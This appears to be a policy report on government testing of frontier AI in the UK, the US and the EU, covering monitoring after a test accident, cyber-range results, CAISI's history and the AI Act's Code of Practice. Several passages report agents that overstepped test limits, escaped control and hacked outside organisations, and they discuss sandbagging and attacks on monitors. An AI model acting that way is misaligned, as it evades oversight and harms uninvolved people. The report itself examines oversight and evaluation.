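- **Monitoring.** New systems watch each test as it runs and can block actions outside its scope.
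- **Design.** Staff plan each test on the assumption that a capable model may overstep, and check that the task has a legitimate solution.

The changes address the causes that AISI identified, and publishing them helps other evaluators who make the same choices. The changes may also make the tests less realistic, since a real attacker has unrestricted internet access, so an agent that fails under the new controls might succeed without them. AISI aims to preserve as much realism as it can, but losing some is probably better than putting uninvolved people at risk.

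AISI also built a test from the accident, and reported in September that GPT-6 Astra took similar unsanctioned actions in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. It had arranged for METR to review the accident itself, though the scope was still under discussion in August. This usefully reverses AISI's role, because a government tester needs outside scrutiny for much the same reasons as a company does.

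### Zero Energy

AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on 1 December, two months after testing resumed. For these tests, the institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Designers usually plant weaknesses in test networks for the model to find, but AISI planted none in this one and put its design through a security review. To succeed, a model would have to find its own way in.

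GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model AISI included for comparison, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing.

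Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of the model's ability on this network. If its true success rate there were below about 78%, a run of 12 would happen less than 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The result is weaker evidence about other networks, which may be better or worse protected. The conditions also favoured the model, because AISI had switched off its safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start. A company with alert defenders might well have stopped it, and a member of the public using the released version would face those safeguards.

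Still, these limitations don't explain why the new models succeeded so consistently when GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI considers the result consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical for hacking. The test is therefore a valuable check on a company's own judgement, although here OpenAI had already reached the more cautious conclusion. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. One advantage of a government tester is that its warning can reach the agency responsible for national defences without going through the company that made the model.

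### Advice without legal force

The accidents of 2026 also led AISI to look beyond the moment of release. On 12 October 2026, it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which argues that progress has outpaced several risk management practices and that dangers now arise while a model is still in development. AISI wants to work with developers on practices that could later become formal technical standards. It had already begun some work of this kind, such as attacking the monitors that frontier companies use to watch their own models internally.

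*AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes AISI's statement as technical guidance on gaps in training and evaluation. AISI says it is not trying to impose requirements on developers. That is probably the only realistic position for a body without legal powers, and companies may share more with a partner than with an inspector. But voluntary guidance is least useful when a developer doesn't want to follow it.

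AISI's access is just as voluntary. In autumn 2026 it lost early access to new models for 17 days, after the White House asked companies to let US agencies review them first. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take such access for granted and should develop other kinds of work. They suggest, for example, that it help set standards for private testing firms, which the UK's national accreditation body could then certify. Certifying testers instead of models wouldn't conflict with AISI's refusal to call a model safe, and helping to set the standards would give AISI a role that didn't depend on any company's goodwill.

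### Institutes elsewhere

Other governments copied the UK quickly. According to a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, summarised in Whittaker's *AI Safety Institutes*, the process that led to the Bletchley summit strongly influenced the first three institutes, in the UK, the US and Japan. All three built their work around evaluating advanced models. In November 2025, Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* listed seven institutes besides the UK's, in the US, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India, and called the UK's "the only well-resourced institute". A year later, Cavanaugh and Camilleri counted similar bodies in ten other countries.

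Whether a country has an institute is a poor guide to how well it can test frontier models. AISI has spent thousands of hours on its test suites and has working relationships with the main American developers. A smaller institute can run Inspect on a released model, but it may not have the staff or access to examine an unreleased one.

The institutes formed an international network in 2024. Its members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Like the UK institute, the network has dropped "Safety" from its name, and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). In 2025 its members jointly tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity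 threats.

At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, the network presented its first guide to best practice. The guide (NAAIMES, 2026) excludes red teaming, agent evaluations and expert assessments of capability, partly because more specialised guides already cover agents. Starting with automated tests is reasonable, since they are the easiest to standardise and share. But AISI's cyber ranges are agent evaluations, and its findings about safeguards depend on red teaming, so the guide covers little of the testing that produced AISI's most serious results.

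The UK supplements the network with bilateral agreements. AISI has partnered with institutes in Canada, France and Australia. In June 2026, the UK and Germany issued a joint statement on the safety and security of advanced AI.

### China's arrangements

China is not on the network's list of members, but it has its own institutes, including the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI). *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), written for the World Internet Conference, is the most detailed recent account of the country's approach. Zeng Yi of Beijing-AISI helped lead the work. Staff from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and other Chinese companies contributed, so it is more useful as a description of China's arrangements than as an independent judgement of them.

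China relies more than the UK on binding rules for particular uses of AI. It has issued measures on generative AI services, the labelling of AI-generated content and services that imitate human interaction, along with guidance on agents. The binding rules give the authorities legal powers that AISI lacks, but rules for services offered to the public don't automatically cover a model that a developer uses only internally. Chinese companies have also signed a voluntary AI safety commitment organised by an industry alliance.

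Qiao and colleagues recommend much the same approach to testing as Western institutes. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, they want dangerous-capability evaluations and red teaming before deployment, with capability thresholds set in advance. They also call for countries to coordinate their evaluations so that others can compare and review the results. Agreement on method helps, but it doesn't give Chinese and Western testers access to each other's unreleased models.

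Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, a separate international body that China helped to create. Its founding membership is nearly three times the size of the testing network's. Its purposes include promoting beneficial, safe and fair AI, a much broader task than measuring what models can do.

Qiao and colleagues also compared how well 24 countries had prepared for frontier AI, using 22 indicators and information up to the end of August 2026. Most countries did relatively well on institutions and organisation but worse on technical evaluation and on verifying that developers comply. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Like SaferAI's grades for companies, these results are based on public documents, but the pattern is plausible because founding an institute takes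 much less time than learning to test a frontier model or persuading companies to report their accidents.

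## The US government's testing centre under two administrations

The United States announced an AI safety institute in the week of the Bletchley Park summit. Since then, a new president has revoked the order behind it, the government has renamed it twice, and three directors have left. The institute still tests unreleased models, and it has agreements with more companies than it did under the president who founded it.

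### Promises, an order and an institute

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made promises to the White House about AI safety. The eight commitments were not binding, according to Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). In the first, the companies promised red teaming by people inside and outside each company. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) lists the subjects of the red teaming as misuse, risks to society and national security dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS called the commitments a valuable first step but said binding regulation had to follow (CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

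One binding rule followed on 30 October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. The order used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence, to make developers of the most powerful systems report to the government. They had to report the results of their own tests but didn't have to let the government run any. The Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) records that companies had by then reported their red-teaming results, their plans to train powerful models and the large computing clusters they owned. The department had also proposed making these reports quarterly.

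The new US AI Safety Institute was responsible for government testing. The Department of Commerce (2023) placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had more than 120 years of experience in measurement. The institute had no regulatory powers, but it would help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and would give researchers environments in which to study new risks.

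The institute's first director was Elizabeth Kelly, a White House adviser who, according to the Department of Commerce, had helped design the executive order. Paul Christiano, who founded METR's former parent organisation, and Christina Knight, a policy adviser, joined early. Knight describes the institute's beginnings in *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025), and argues that the government had to do some of this research itself because many independent researchers couldn't afford the computing power.

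But the institute had little money of its own. Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute* gives its initial budget as $10 million and the 2025 request as $82.7 million. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the centre still gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its UK counterpart receives (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

The institute made up for some of this by working with outsiders. The Department of Commerce had assembled a consortium of about 280 members by October 2024. The institute also agreed to develop tests with Scale AI, a private company. Scale said developers of any size could take the tests with it and choose whether to share the results with the government. This would spare the government the cost of its own testing infrastructure, but a developer could keep an alarming result private.

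### The first agreements with companies

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from each company before and after their public release, and would work with each company on ways to evaluate abilities and to assess and reduce risks. It also planned to suggest safety improvements in collaboration with the UK institute, its partner in the joint tests of late 2024.

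The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that they also did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover all frontier companies. Google, for example, had signed the 2023 commitments but had no such agreement.

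Two months later, Biden issued a National Security Memorandum that made the institute the centre of work on testing advanced models across the government. The institute already focused on security. According to Knight, its early mandate covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and the risk of models helping to develop other models in harmful ways.

### From safety to standards

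President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which removed the basis for the duty to report. The institute survived the revocation; Knight recalls that the order had led to its creation without mentioning it directly. The institute's access to models depended on the two companies' consent. However, Kelly left before the institute was renamed, and Knight moved to Scale AI.

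In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that national security had long served as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The statement also set out CAISI's new remit.

| | US AI Safety Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
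| Purpose | Lead federal work on AI safety and trust | Serve as industry's main contact in government for testing and research |
| Dangers | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; AI that helps develop AI | "Demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Rival countries' models | No separate task in the founding announcement | Assess their abilities and adoption, and look for backdoors and covert behaviour |
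| Other governments | Coordinate with allied institutes | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology |
| AI-generated content | Develop standards for authenticating it | No task |

The weapons and hacking tests carried over almost unchanged. The danger most clearly dropped is AI that helps develop AI, which both OpenAI and Anthropic treat as a reason for stronger safeguards. CAISI can still study it, because its list of demonstrable risks is introduced with "such as", but a danger that hasn't happened yet is harder to call demonstrable.

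CAISI also took on aims that could conflict with neutral measurement. A March presentation by NIST (2026) listed the centre's focus areas, which included spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI and tracking competition with China. These aims give the centre a reason to find fault with Chinese models.

Its published tests have concentrated on those models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in 2025 that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In 2026 the centre assessed a newer DeepSeek model and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It also tested Kimi K3 that year, together with the UK.

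To compare countries, CAISI puts models on a scale where an extra 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points above it has odds of ten to one, or a 91% chance, and a model 200 points above it has a 76% chance. Readers can use the scale to see how far one country's best model trails another's, but only on the tasks CAISI has chosen.

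Some of the centre's findings are more favourable to Chinese models. In July 2026, NIST (2026) found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to hijack or jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight (publicly downloadable) models it had evaluated, though it added that users who run such a model on their own computers can still get around its safeguards. The partnership with the UK on Kimi K3 also offers some reassurance about impartiality, since the UK has less interest in promoting American products.

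### New agreements and missing leaders

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match the Trump administration's priorities. All five companies had now agreed to government testing before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased advanced models.

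Developers often provided CAISI with versions of their models that had reduced safeguards or none. The agreements also allow tests in classified environments, and experts from across government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. Classified testing is probably the strongest reason to have a government tester, because some knowledge about weapons is secret and a private evaluator may be unable to check whether a model's answer would help someone build one.

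But the public can see very little of this work. The model assessments NIST has listed since the renaming are of Chinese systems, whereas the institute previously published the tests of American models it ran jointly with the UK. Readers therefore cannot use CAISI's reports to check American companies' system cards.

The centre also struggled to keep a director. Collin Burns lasted less than a week (24matins, 2026, *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va*), and the Associated Press reported that the government had fired him. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned without a public explanation in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's head has been acting director since. Few companies with much choice would send their most sensitive models to a partner whose leadership changed this often, so the growth in agreements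 suggests that they valued good relations with the government more than they valued CAISI itself.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order of his own on advanced AI, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it concerns defending computer systems against AI-assisted attacks. Section 3 sets up a voluntary review for powerful models:

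1. Federal agencies develop a classified test of hacking ability and a threshold on it. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes this determination after consulting other officials.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
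4. The government and the developer together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The order expressly creates no licence or other mandatory approval for releasing a model, and it doesn't specify what should happen if the government finds something alarming. It gives CAISI no role by name. The departments of the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security lead the work and only have to consult the Secretary of Commerce, through NIST's director.

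The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, said the review might miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or 30 days was too short. The order also came with no new money. The review covers only hacking, so a model that could help make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. Any testing of it would depend on CAISI's separate agreements.

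"Voluntary" may also understate the pressure on companies. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, and suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' compliance with the order. A company that knows the government can do this may see cooperation as safer. This pressure makes the review more likely to work, but it comes from officials' discretion rather than published rules.

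The order gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework. A White House official confirmed that they had met the deadline and were discussing next steps, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the White House did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or when companies would start using it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

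The UK institute's reason for secrecy also applies to the test questions here, which could also show attackers what worries the government. The case for keeping the rest of the framework secret is much weaker. Disclosing who takes part, how long a review lasts and what the government may do with a model would not reveal how to pass the tests.

### The criticism from the Federation of American Scientists

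Mingyan Liu made the most detailed criticism of the order in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026). She objected that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. She also objected that the order gives no criteria for selecting trusted partners, so nobody can judge whether the government has chosen them properly. These partners get the most capable models before anyone else, which could be worth a great deal to them.

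Liu proposed two changes. The Department of Defense would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's national security centre or MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would then publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the functions they perform.

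The second proposal would cost little and reveal nothing about the classified test. The first is more doubtful. It would take up time in a review that may already be too short, though Liu thinks the burden would be manageable because the centres already have secure facilities and contracts with the department. The centres would be independent of AI companies, but the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would choose them. They would probably catch technical errors, but might be slower to challenge a decision the department wanted.

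The administration does not appear to have answered Liu directly. When the Associated Press asked about the testing centre a month later, the White House did not respond to the specific questions but pointed to a new task force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers.

### The dispute over who tests first

The order concerned American agencies and companies, but the same reasoning soon affected the UK. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) writes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the National Cyber Director's office and that a British official confirmed Politico's account.

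A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. The official gave a second reason: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the UK institute and announced that only a set of US organisations could use it.

The security argument is partly convincing. If a model can find unknown flaws in American networks, a few weeks' head start would let the government repair some of them. But this is a stronger reason to delay wide access than to delay access for a small group of allied testers, who might find dangers that the Americans had missed. Two governments that test at the same time can also compare results before release. If they test in sequence, either the second has less time or the launch is delayed.

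On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that developers could again give the UK early access. Reuters, in a report carried by the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), interpreted the change as a softer stance on international safety work. Representatives of Trump and the two companies had not yet commented.

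### A longer name and a shorter distance to the White House

In September, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" and announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. This renaming changed far less than the one in 2025. The remit on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is nearly the same as Lutnick's, with "SI" in place of "AI".

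A change in who supervises the centre may matter more. On 12 October, The Information reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that a White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre.

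Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, since people would have more reason to put pressure on a centre with more influence over policy. Publishing results would be one protection, because changed conclusions are harder to hide once the evidence is public. In August, however, members of Congress had begun asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

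The centre still published some material. By early December, NIST's list included an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, and guidance on handling incidents during training and evaluation. The centre was also seeking comments on draft practices for uplift studies. Its remit doesn't mention accidents during development, so the guidance on incidents suggests that the escapes of 2026 had widened the centre's work in practice.

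### Why testing survived

National security is the most obvious explanation. Knight, in an interview recorded before the 2025 renaming, saw no shift in what the world's institutes worked on. She thought "safety" had always been a slightly misleading label for the American institute, which existed to prevent disasters that would hold back innovation. A new administration could keep most of the tests and change only the justification.

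This explains which tests survived, but not why the duties placed on others disappeared. Trump revoked Biden's reporting rule even though it also concerned dangerous models and rested on a defence law. The main difference was that companies had consented to the agreements, which imposed no legal duty. An administration opposed to regulation therefore had little reason to end them, and the centre cost only $10 million a year.

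The companies also had reasons to keep the centre. It gave them one main contact in government and free advice on their models, and its new remit included defending them against foreign regulation. By August 2026, OpenAI was urging policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The government was also becoming a larger customer, which gave it a reason to test models whatever its views on safety policy. CAISI had agreed to help evaluate AI that federal agencies might buy, and a presidential memorandum of 5 June directed national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff.

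None of this required testing to expand as it did in 2026. In 2025, Knight knew of no result that called for extreme precautions. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its hacking abilities. The three new company agreements followed in May and the executive order in June. Mythos Preview's hacking abilities may explain the expansion. The order fits this explanation well because it focuses narrowly on hacking. The agreements fit it less well, since CAISI may have begun negotiating them before April.

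The voluntary arrangement that helped the centre survive also makes it easy to change. One secretary could rewrite its remit in a press statement, and a later one could do the same. On 25 June, the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A law would make the centre harder to abolish, but Congress would still have to provide the money separately.

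## Testing as a legal duty in the European Union and US states

The British and American government institutes can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. In August 2025, the European Union began legally requiring developers of the most capable models to test them. California, New York and Illinois have since adopted narrower laws, which mostly require a company to publish its own safety policy and report on how it manages the risks.

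### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced abilities. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models by standardised, up-to-date methods, including documented adversarial tests. Providers must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

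The Act doesn't specify which tests to run, how long they should take or when outsiders should run them. Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice to fill these gaps, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test frontier models. A company can sign the Code or show another way that it complies with the Act. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance, even for a company that has signed it.

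### When to test and when to stop

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires light tests throughout a model's life and a full assessment at least once before release. The company chooses the "trigger points" for the light tests in advance. A trigger might be a certain amount of computing power, a stage of training or the moment when more people get access. The full assessment has four steps:

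1. The company identifies the risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
2. It analyses each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could come about, and estimating how likely and how severe that harm would be.
3. It compares the results with limits it has already written down. For the four compulsory risks, these are measurable tiers of ability, and at least one tier must lie above the model's current level. The company must leave a safety margin in case, for example, its tests failed to bring out the model's best performance.
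4. If a risk is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards and begins again at step one.

A signatory of the Code may develop, release or use a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Anthropic, which has signed the Code, removed a similar promise from its own policy in February 2026. The Code makes no exception for a company whose competitors go ahead anyway. But each company decides what "acceptable" means, so it could set its limits high enough that they rarely block a model.

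The Code's list of compulsory risks gives companies less freedom to choose which risks they assess. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and three months later the Code made harmful manipulation one of the four risks that every signatory must assess.

The company must repeat the assessment if its case for the model's safety weakens significantly. This could happen when the model gets new tools, when a similar model comes close to causing a serious accident, or when researchers find a much better way to test. A signatory must normally update its report to the regulator at least every six months for its most capable models.

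### How thorough the tests must be

The Code requires the results of a full evaluation to be accurate for the test conditions, a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test, and reproducible by other researchers. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. They must also do some open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour. This requirement partly answers a 2023 objection that testers can't test for a threat nobody has imagined.

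Test teams need suitable expertise, enough computing power and adequate access to the model, which can include its internal workings and a version with few safeguards. They also need enough time. The Code suggests 20 business days for most evaluations, but only as an example, and a company can argue that a familiar test takes less.

Much of the Code depends on the word "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues, whose study of outside testers' access came out six months after the Code, object that it calls for appropriate access without specifying what this means in practice. The Code's glossary defines the word as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing the risk, which doesn't settle a disagreement between a tester who wants to see a model's internals and a company that thinks an ordinary interface is enough. This leaves the company to decide first what access is appropriate, although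 some vagueness is useful in rules for a technology that changes every few months.

### Outside evaluators and the two exceptions

Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must have both their own staff and qualified outsiders evaluate the model. The outside evaluators can't depend on the company financially or let it control their conclusions. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* welcomes this as an answer to the old complaint that companies evaluate their own models.

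A company may do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that the company knows well. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk. It must not create a materially different way for harm to happen, and the company must have no other reason to think it more dangerous.

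This exception saves outside testers from spending weeks on a small update, but it could also let several generations of models go without an outside test, each only slightly more capable than the last. A model that qualifies for the exception can serve as the reference for the next one, as long as it has passed the company's own full assessment and the regulator has its report. The earliest reference can be a model released before the Code existed.

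The second exception applies when a company has searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few organisations can test a frontier model, so some companies may need this exception.

After a model's release, the Code also requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, to its written reasoning where that exists, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. This gives evaluators much better protection than METR had under its confidentiality agreement with OpenAI. But the limit on delays is part of the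 rules on monitoring released models, so it doesn't clearly protect someone who tests a model before launch.

### What the regulator receives

By the time it releases a model, the company must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, what would make that reasoning fail, how the company ran each relevant test and what the results were. The company may redact only what national security laws require. If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company may send a shorter report first and the full one up to 15 business days later.

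The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These help the AI Office notice, for example, that a model got a low score because it refused to answer. Five samples would include at least one refusal about 97% of the time if the model refused in half of the runs (1 − 0.5⁵), but only about 10% of the time if it refused in 2% of them (1 − 0.98⁵). The Office can ask for more samples, and the company must then provide a sufficiently large number.

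The public gets much less information than the regulator. Companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information. The Code therefore lets the regulator, but not outside researchers, check a company's system card against the underlying evidence.

Deadlines for reporting an incident start when the company learns that its model was involved. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental rights. It must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

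### Who signed

According to TechInformed, more than 25 companies, none of them Chinese, had signed the code by early August 2025. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that covers testing.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Euronews (2025) reported that Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta still has to obey the Act. Refusing to sign probably makes this harder, because Meta has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough, while signatories can follow a procedure the Commission has already accepted.

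### Powers since August 2026

The AI Office couldn't enforce these duties for the first year. It gained that power on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office also has a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies.

The European Commission can now demand information and test a model itself. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can require the same access that the provider's own employees have, including to the model's weights and source code. It can also appoint independent experts to do the testing and make the provider switch off logging so that the company can't watch the testing. No outside tester in the UK or the US has a legal right to anything similar.

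The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The limit is therefore €600 million for a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for any provider with a turnover below €500 million.

Lawyers disagree about whether the European Commission can keep a dangerous model off the market. *Article 93*, the Commission's page with the text of that part of the Act, shows that it may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The July regulation goes further and lets the Commission order an urgent halt to a release, even before it opens formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the law. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told MLex (2026), a news service on regulation, that the AI Office cannot keep a model off the market and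 can only impose fines, which seems too pessimistic given these powers. He is more convincing on the practical point that an order may achieve little if people can still get the model on the internet.

The AI Office may also be too small to use these powers often. Before enforcement began, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the Office, and on 9 October it held a special meeting on models that had escaped human control. But most of the panel's members have academic jobs and can't replace a permanent testing team.

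### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission used its new powers almost immediately. It sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, according to MLex, but didn't name them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

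In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked other organisations during the summer. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said the Office's requests in general concerned security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

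By 6 December 2026 the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that the Commission might do so in December or January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU.

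The Act does not apply to research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. Both companies' models broke out during tests, so some lawyers think the Act does not cover the incidents. The Commission told MLex that internal use, including tests like these, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), which predates the incidents, gives some support to the Commission's view. It explains that a provider can place a model on the market by building it into its own system and putting that system into service. It makes an exception for purely internal processes, but not for models with systemic risk. A frontier model that staff use every day as a coding agent could therefore be covered before any customer has it. The argument is weaker for a model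 that staff are only testing, because a test doesn't obviously put anything into service.

The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. That phrase more naturally describes a trial that a company plans to hold outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had planned an isolated test. However, an agent that attacks a live website is plainly acting in the real world, whatever its developer intended. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that the law can't leave a "regulatory black hole" around an experimental agent that has escaped.

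Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to state its interpretation soon and thinks judging case by case leaves companies too uncertain. If the exemption covers escaped models, he wants the Act updated.

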